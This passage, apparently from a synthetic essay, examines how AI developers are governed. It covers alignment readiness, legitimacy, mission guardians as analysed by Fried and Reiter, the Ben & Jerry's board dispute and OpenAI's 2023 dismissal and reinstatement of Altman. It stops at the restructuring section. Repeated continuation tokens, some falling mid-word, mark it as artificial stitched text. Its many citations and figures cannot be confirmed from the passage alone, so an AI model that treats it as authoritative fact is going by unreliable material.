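Some researchers reply that enough investment would produce the means. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that people could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. But his figure assumes both significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination, and a company on its own can provide only the investment. Jan Leike points out that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved.

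Others expect AI to do much of the missing work. Pachocki himself plans to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by an alignment researcher, rejects the idea that today's models are aligned well enough to take over the work. Its author expects AI to help, but thinks that progress will take repeated rounds of experiments and that people shouldn't wait for AI to solve the problem. Using a model to check its successor also raises the difficulty Pachocki describes, because the developer has to know it can trust the checker.

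The hardest objection to answer is that nobody else is better prepared. Brundage said the world in general was no readier, and he urged Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly so that the government could think clearly about AI policy. *The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, extends the argument from speed, warning that governments that don't catch up with AI soon may never do so. If nobody knows how to monitor these systems, giving the decision to an agency won't change that. The lack of capacity is therefore a better reason to go slowly than to put any particular institution in charge.

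### Legitimacy

Even if a developer solved alignment and had no reason to rush, its decisions would affect millions of people who had no say in choosing its directors. *The Right to AI* (2025) states the underlying democratic principle that the public should have input into decisions that affect it.

Developers' own employees say AI's effects could be large. Brundage expects AI to take over tasks that people can do remotely, and worries about those who badly need such work. Pachocki warns of an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Satellite internet already offers an example from war. In 2022 and 2023 Ukraine's forces came to depend on Elon Musk's Starlink service, and Chatham House (2024) says this left people uncertain who had the final say over its use.

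Legal scholars have developed the argument furthest. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that private companies which set and enforce rules for speech and opportunity exercise public authority in practice, without the public authorisation that normally goes with it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) explains that AI developers came to hold such a position without seizing it improperly, because the ability to build powerful AI is concentrated in a few firms and brings with it the authority to define what the technology means. Developers reason in the same way when they go from "we understand it best" to "we should decide".

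Others share this objection. In April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in The Globe and Mail against giving private companies unilateral control over AI that affects security and safety (Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2026). *Take Back the Future*, an essay from the campaigning think tank Common Wealth, argues that the public has no collective say in the direction of AI development.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing the constitution it wrote for Claude doesn't give Anthropic a right to impose it. The paper is answering a common defence, that somebody has to write the rules and a company like Anthropic at least writes them thoughtfully and in public. It points out that Anthropic's own researchers had shown that democratic input was workable and would lead to different results, and it proposes that members of the public help draft the documents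 that guide training. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* prefers binding public law, rules that companies and public bodies make together, and ways for the people affected to challenge them.

A better defence compares AI companies with other businesses. Elected legislatures let drugmakers, carmakers and banks make decisions that can ruin strangers' lives, within limits. On this view, lawmakers who leave AI companies free to release a model have authorised them to do so. This argument would be more convincing if lawmakers knew what they were permitting. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Toner (2024) focused on a gap between what people discuss inside leading AI companies and what they discuss in public.

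Defenders can also ask which public should decide. An act of Congress would give Americans a voice but leave most of the people AI affects without one. This is a real difficulty for anyone who takes the democratic principle literally, but it makes legitimacy a matter of degree. Voters in one country can at least remove a government that handles AI badly, while people outside a developer cannot remove its board.

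The argument also applies to company decisions that critics like. Anthropic's refusal to give the Department of War unrestricted use of its models pleased many people who distrust AI companies, but it was also a case of a private firm setting terms for an elected government. One could reasonably answer that declining to sell something is different from ruling over people, but that distinction gets harder to maintain as a government comes to depend on a few suppliers.

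### What a better board could fix

Company A would wait even without an outside penalty if its directors had nothing to gain from profit and subtracted 6 from the value of any early release to account for the danger to strangers. With the original numbers, they would value releasing alone at 3 and releasing alongside company B at −2, so they would wait whatever B did. Their judgement would have the same effect as the earlier penalty of 6. This is the best answer to Toner and McCauley, because OpenAI's board may have failed only for lack of power to enforce its decision, and a stronger board might succeed.

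However, if B has an ordinary board, it will still release, collecting 9 while A gets −1. A's directors then have to keep the company going, and keep their own jobs, while its investors and employees watch B take its customers. So good boards fully solve the incentive problem only if every serious competitor has one, or if the careful company can survive losing.

A company's board can only partly make up for a lack of technical means. It can hire safety staff, demand test results and refuse to go faster than the evidence allows, but it can't give its scientists a monitoring method that nobody has invented.

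Self-regulation cannot make developers' decisions legitimate. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had directors who were wise, well informed and indifferent to money, a translator whose work disappeared because of their decision would have had no part in choosing them and no way to remove them. As public benefit corporations, the companies don't even owe her a duty she could enforce in court. A company could let the public elect directors with the power to overrule its managers and investors, but it would then answer to an outside body and no longer be regulating itself.

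## The case against boards that can overrule investors

A board that can sacrifice profit for a company's mission may do so without advancing that mission. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that critics of mission guardians have overlooked this danger. The usual complaint is that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares all push the company towards profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors while bringing about the opposite of what the guardians intended. They call this "double trouble".

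Fried and Reiter argue that shareholders who want profit can pay directors in stock and vote them out if they fail, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward a director for producing it. A company can therefore protect its guardians from pressure, but it can't give them a financial reason to do the job well. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", people who are supposed to act for others but answer only to themselves.

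### Ben & Jerry's

Critics' main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

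For about twenty years, the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. According to a complaint the board later filed in court, it objected in 2008 when the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the board did what its supporters hoped it would.

The conflict became open over sales in Israel. Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. But according to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law doesn't let a company sell in some places under Israeli control while refusing to sell in others, so the company couldn't stop sales in the settlements without leaving Israel altogether.

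Ben & Jerry's announced on 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had a sentence added saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that sentence and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him everything he needed to run the business, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name. The directors' attempt to end his sales had turned a licence with six months left into a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory.

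The board sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever's promises included buying almonds from a Palestinian collective and paying $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could refuse consent only on reasonable grounds. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed its public statements, which Unilever denied. An arbitrator had already found one of Unilever's refusals reasonable.

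By then Unilever had decided to get rid of its ice cream brands. It spun them off in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the parent company's two appointees on the board. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

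### Too much power or too little

The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, though it is hard to say by how much. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also list the chief executive's departure as a consequence, although the Reuters headline they cite for it mentions a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

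Their other charge, that the directors defeated their own purpose, is stronger. Fried and Reiter think the Israeli decision fell outside the board's mission, which dealt with matters such as sustainable farming and had to be nonpartisan, though the directors disagreed. Either way, the directors wanted the sales to stop, and the sales became permanent. The settlement did get money for causes the directors supported. Fried and Reiter treat that money as a cost the board extracted from Unilever, but the directors may have seen it as a partial success.

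The directors had enough power to start a fight with Unilever but not enough to win it, because Unilever controlled the money, the staff and even the company's website. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the parent company instead. It argues that a purpose-driven subsidiary is dangerously exposed when nothing checks an owner with different motives, and it calls for legal duties to protect such companies. Magnum's actions in December 2025 fit this argument rather well. Fried and Reiter class the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum, the new owner, removed them within weeks by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that whether the move was legal is still disputed, and that for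 more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the directors.

Their second example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, which ended with Altman returning and most of the directors leaving. As at Ben & Jerry's, the guardians had the formal authority to make a decision but could not make it last.

### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter propose letting investors dismiss the guardians. They praise Anthropic for including what they call a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

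Fried and Reiter expect the rule to work mainly by deterrence. Directors chosen by the trustees could delay a model or spend more on safety, but they would know that going much further than investors could tolerate might end the arrangement. Fried told Gioino that guardians can use their power to steer a company, but he expects them to back off if investors strongly object. Fried and Reiter think investors would use their own power only against guardians who were behaving unreasonably. In their view, if humanity were really in danger, most investors would not want to remove the guardians, and those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

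This works if investors can tell a real danger from a false alarm. The hard cases will probably involve ambiguous test results, which a trustee may read as a warning and an investor as the start of an expensive delay. Investors would then be judging whether the guardians acted reasonably while having billions of dollars at stake. Fried and Reiter concede that their remedy, while reducing the risk that guardians do too much, makes them more likely to do too little. That may be a bad trade for someone worried about the model, even if it is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy the stock.

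The paper is written mostly for investors. In a footnote, Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. They also advise governments not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. Even if one or two do, they write, "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable projects that the guarded ones give up. This is the same problem that a careful board faced in the release game between companies A and B.

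Critics of these boards predict that few companies will copy OpenAI's structure. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found their own AI companies and did not give them guardians.

### Amoral drift

Other scholars worry about what happens when investors keep their power. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes an "amoral drift" in which publicly traded companies gradually shed their moral commitments.

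Amoral drift doesn't require bad shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that in Hart and Zingales's theory, people give up money to prevent harm only as far as they feel responsible for it, and in a company with many owners, nobody feels very responsible.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to raise profits by dropping the company's safeguards. A shareholder with 100 shares loses $1,000 by refusing if the bid succeeds without her. Her refusal saves the safeguards only if her shares decide the outcome, and the chance of that might be 1 in 10,000. Even if she would pay $100,000 to keep the safeguards, refusing is worth only $10 to her on average. So she sells, and so do thousands of others who also wanted to keep them. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is Hart and Zingales's.)

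A board that expects a takeover bid may drop the safeguards itself to raise the share price and deter bidders. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so safeguards can erode even without a takeover threat.

Their possible remedies include writing the safeguards into the company's charter, giving some shares extra votes, and entrenching a board like a charitable foundation's. They also propose letting shareholders vote directly on company policy. The entrenched board resembles what Fried and Reiter warn against.

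Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies within weeks of Altman's dismissal. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. He still expected creative structures to "struggle" against the profit motive, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

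The Harvard Law Review chapter identifies a weakness in these structures. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also depend on what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", people and companies with a large stake in future profits, such as employees paid in shares and technology companies that supply computing power. An engineer who may become rich when the company lists its stock can pressure a board by threatening to leave, without owning any voting shares. If this is right, a kill switch would give investors extra power over guardians who already face strong pressure from staff and suppliers.

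OpenAI's crisis is evidence for both sides. Fried and Reiter see guardians who nearly destroyed a company, while the chapter describes a supplier and a workforce overpowering a board. Both descriptions can be true. Whether the board did too much or too little depends partly on whether it was right about Altman, which neither theory can establish. In lecture slides on AI companies, Gadinis (2026) takes a more modest view of legal structure, arguing that it widens the freedom to choose but never guarantees the choice.

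### Companies that foundations control

More than three for-profit companies have had guardians who can override investors, so Gioino's claim that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever installed them is not literally true. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker with public shareholders. A charitable trust that funds a school holds about 80% of the votes in The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. People who choose their own successors run both the foundation and the trust. Citing research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, Fried and Reiter call Novo Nordisk one of many successful Danish companies that foundations control. The brewer Carlsberg is another.

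Fried and Reiter make the narrower claim that they know of only three firms that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with the investors' interests from the beginning. Their definition excludes Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla because they have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling bodies want the company to make money.

The Danish foundation has four objectives: to give Novo Nordisk and related firms a stable basis for their business and research, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The money for the last three comes from the company. Fried and Reiter quote two other legal scholars, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who find that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

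The distinction is fair, but it leaves less evidence. Excluding companies where guardians and investors get along because their aims agree leaves the ones most likely to have a fight. Two of the three did, one of them after two decades of managing its disagreements in private. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians will always cause trouble, and there are too few cases to tell how often they do.

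The Danish companies also show that guardians can overrule investors on some matters without disaster. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's control deters takeover bids, even those that other shareholders might like to accept. This blocks takeovers, the route by which Hart and Zingales expect a company's morals to decline. But it gives the foundation no reason to turn down a profitable drug, because the foundation does good by spending the profits. An AI guardian may have to stop its company from making a profitable product.

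A guardian's financial stake can affect how it judges safety risks. Suppose a safety delay lowers a developer's value by $10 billion. A foundation that owns 26% of the company, as OpenAI's did after the restructuring, loses $2.6 billion that it could have spent on its causes. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing, because the Trust's special share pays no dividends and carries no right to the company's assets. The foundation has a reason to avoid pointless delays, which should reassure investors, but also a reason to hope that a worrying test result is a mistake. Trustees without a stake can judge the result more impartially, but a wrong decision costs them no money.

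### Where the three views part

Evidence can help to answer at least five questions on which three groups disagree: those who trust developers to govern themselves, those who think developers lack the means to do so, and those who fear the people who would oversee them.

- Can a guardian overrule money and staff? The case for insulating a board depends on it. Toner and McCauley came away from OpenAI's board doubting it. Fried and Reiter add that an attempt can leave a company less safe than before.
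- Does a guardian's control survive renegotiation? Companies that need money go back to investors, who may ask for different terms. Defenders of guardians need the original powers to last. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change its 2025 agreement should its structure get in the way of a stock market listing.
- Do written commitments bind? Defenders of self-regulation expect a company to keep its published rules when they become expensive, and those who stress competition expect it to rewrite them. Ben & Jerry's had detailed contracts, and the two sides still spent years in court over what they meant.
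- Are developers competent in a crisis? The arguments from knowledge and speed assume that the people closest to a model will understand what has gone wrong and act quickly. Brundage and Pachocki give reasons to doubt that they have the tools. Guardians can be incompetent too, as the ice cream directors were if they overestimated their power.
- Would outsiders do better? Toner and McCauley want governments to regulate, while defenders of self-regulation reply that legislatures are slow and poorly informed. Fried and Reiter agree that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this fast. They also suspect that the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit may lack the will, the means or the political clout to enforce its mission.

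## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to take him back. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether a board charged with protecting an AI developer's mission can overrule the company's investors and employees, because these directors clearly had the legal authority to dismiss him.

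### The design

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could vote out its directors. The directors' duty was to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI, and to help it instead, because it feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A charity can make such a promise more easily than a business, and OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it.

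The Charter has no procedure for keeping the promise. Nobody is assigned to decide whether a rival is "value-aligned", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, and a company that believes this will find it hard to conclude that a rival should finish building AGI. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise.

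By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, later testified that OpenAI had had "reasonable success" with donations but needed far more. The nonprofit therefore created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and limited what its investors and employees could earn. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). If a $10 million stake produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

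A cap that high limits returns only if the company is extraordinarily successful. TechCrunch reported fears that OpenAI would become no different from other AI start-ups. The company negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of five times, a $10 million investment would earn at most $50 million.

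In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that the cap on investors' returns removed the incentive to pursue unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. This is true of investors who have reached their cap, since they gain nothing from further profit, but those below it still lose money when the company loses value. The cap therefore does little to stop them from fighting a board that threatens the business. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025.

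The nonprofit's main protection was its board's legal control of OpenAI LP, whose primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. OpenAI put this warning in big purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

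The board could also choose and dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony reflects fairly standard law.

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and the chairman, Greg Brockman, worked for the company. The other three were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, and none of them held equity. The three outsiders weren't a majority, so they needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

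### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and three other directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that this had hindered their oversight, but they gave no example. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

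Brockman resigned the same day. Three others did too, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Pachocki later returned. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power, reacted calmly at first, saying that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

Support for the new arrangement didn't last through the weekend. On Saturday 18 November the directors faced pressure to reverse their decision, and Fortune (2023) describes Microsoft as leading the investors who pushed for Altman's return. Murati joined the effort to bring him back, although the directors had chosen her to replace him. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", but her testimony is only second-hand evidence of the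 calls.

On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered to take Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that the directors also met Anthropic during the crisis to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing. The talks were probably the closest it has come to doing so, although nobody was claiming that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

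On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and few buyers would have paid that price if the staff had left. Sutskever signed too, and testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. He was the only one of the four directors with a financial stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though that doesn't prove the stake influenced him.

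Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors who had hired him gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but not yet as a director, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The new board would have an outside law firm investigate the events.

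Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but it gave input on who should join OpenAI's board after Altman's return. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described Microsoft's role as making suggestions.

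### What the directors explained later

The directors gave most of their reasons after Altman had returned as chief executive. In a podcast in 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board couldn't tell how well those processes worked. She also said he had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

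Toner testified about the dismissal in the spring of 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which failed because he had filed it too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said that no single act led to the dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

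McCauley said the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document with evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

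Altman denied trying to deceive the board and told the court there had been "misunderstandings," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other current directors.

Several of the witnesses against Altman had reasons to resent him or to want OpenAI to do badly. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati had founded competing companies. But Sutskever and Murati had also helped bring Altman back, and Sutskever still owned billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss. The testimony is good evidence that people close to Altman distrusted him before the dismissal, but it doesn't settle whether each accusation was true, and the court never had to decide that.

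### The review

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings and put Altman back on the board.

WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their reasons in November. They dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about the safety or security of products, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This ruled out the popular theory that they had seen something frightening in the laboratory. But the concerns WilmerHale excluded did not include Altman's statements to the directors themselves, which were what they had complained about.

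The lawyers at WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have dismissed him. That goes too far, because a board may have good reason to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss.

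OpenAI did not publish the report. The summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust, which of the accusations the lawyers examined, or whether they believed them. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The public learned that the directors had acted sincerely but hastily, and did not learn whether they were right to dismiss Altman.

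### How the board did on the four tests

The directors often didn't learn what the company was doing in time to oversee it. They didn't know beforehand about the launch of its most important product, and if Toner is right about the safety processes, they could not have judged whether a model was ready. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people it didn't need one. Schizer testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming the allegation was true. The board learned about Altman's conduct largely from executives who chose to confide in its members, and it had no dependable way of finding out otherwise.

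The board had clear legal authority to act but was poorly equipped to use it. Four directors dismissed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups in a day, and a later review confirmed that they were entitled to. But they had no full investigation to rely on and no successor willing to defend them. Sutskever testified that his colleagues lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

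Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Outsiders could check very little about Altman's dismissal until two and a half years later, when Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony and documents that OpenAI had not volunteered. Few AI developers will have a former co-founder with a grievance and enough money for a three-week trial, so lawsuits like this are not a reliable form of oversight.

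### Why the dismissal failed

McCauley told the court that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". One explanation for Altman's reinstatement in November 2023 is that no legal structure can resist that pressure once a company depends on investors for computing power and on a few hundred people who can work elsewhere. Nadella had complained in a 2022 email that it made no sense to spend so much on OpenAI and "not have control of destiny", but a year later Microsoft had a way to protect itself.

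Microsoft's job offer meant that OpenAI's employees had less to lose by leaving. An engineer who resigned alone would have left her colleagues behind and probably given up a lot of money. If Microsoft hired everyone, she could keep her colleagues, and she had less reason to stay as she expected more of them to go. If the directors had refused to give in, they could have kept legal control of an almost empty organisation while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. That might have damaged OpenAI's mission as well as the company.

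The alternative is that the structure could have worked but these directors used it badly. People on different sides criticised how the directors acted. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, thought they had rushed it. Nadella, who opposed it, called it "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. WilmerHale, working for the board that replaced them, also found the process hasty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes Altman deserved to lose his job, writes in *OpenAI #12* that the two sides fought largely over the public narrative, and that the directors barely took part.

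The directors acted in secret because, Toner said in 2024, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he got any warning. That was a good reason not to tell him on Thursday, but a poor reason to keep refusing to give their own interim chief executive any evidence after the news was out. They had a long document from Sutskever, and Murati had her own complaints. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner testified that Murati didn't want to tell her team about her part in the decision, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors should have found out whether Murati would support them publicly before they put her in charge.

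A more favourable view of the employees is that they provided a check that OpenAI's governance structure lacked. Four unelected directors made a decision that could have destroyed the organisation and would not explain it, and nobody had the legal power to overrule them. On this view, the staff saved OpenAI from the kind of unaccountable guardians that Fried and Reiter warn about.

This would be more persuasive if the employees had had less to gain. Each had also signed an agreement putting the Charter ahead of their own financial stake. Signing the letter didn't necessarily mean they had confidence in Altman, either. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer had made both of the outcomes she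 was choosing between likely, which supports the view that money and staff had more power than the law.

The directors' poor preparation is the best-documented cause of their defeat and probably explains why they lost so quickly, but better preparation might not have saved them. If they had named a credible successor and published their reasons, they might have kept the support of Murati, Shear and some of the staff. Microsoft would still have controlled much of the computing power, however, and the employees would still have had shares to sell.

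Some of the missing evidence must exist. Microsoft's internal messages from that weekend could show whether its executives wanted Altman back regardless of the board's reasons, or turned against the directors only after failing to get an explanation. The first would suggest that the problem lay in the structure, and the second that it lay in the board's conduct. The directors' minutes and legal advice could show whether they considered explaining themselves and why they didn't. It would also help to know how many employees had decided to leave before Microsoft made its offer, and whether those with few or no shares signed as readily as those who stood to make a lot of money. Even all of this would describe only one badly prepared attempt, and finding out whether a board like this can prevail would require observing a well-prepared one.

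## OpenAI after its restructuring

In late 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that gave it a strong reason to weaken its nonprofit. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains that the investment would become debt unless OpenAI turned itself into a more traditional for-profit business, with shares and no cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's directors had lost a fight over one decision in 2023, but now the nonprofit could permanently lose control of the company.

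### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But a charity can't give up its assets as freely as a company can, because state attorneys general supervise it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

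In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation. The Delaware department credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. It may overstate their influence, since OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit, but OpenAI plainly did not want to restructure over the objections of both states. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) presented its restructuring as a way to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies".

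OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced that she, like California Attorney General Rob Bonta, would not object to the recapitalization, on similar terms. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first. The nonprofit therefore owes its surviving powers partly to two elected officials, which weakens the case for citing OpenAI as a success of self-regulation.

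### What OpenAI agreed to

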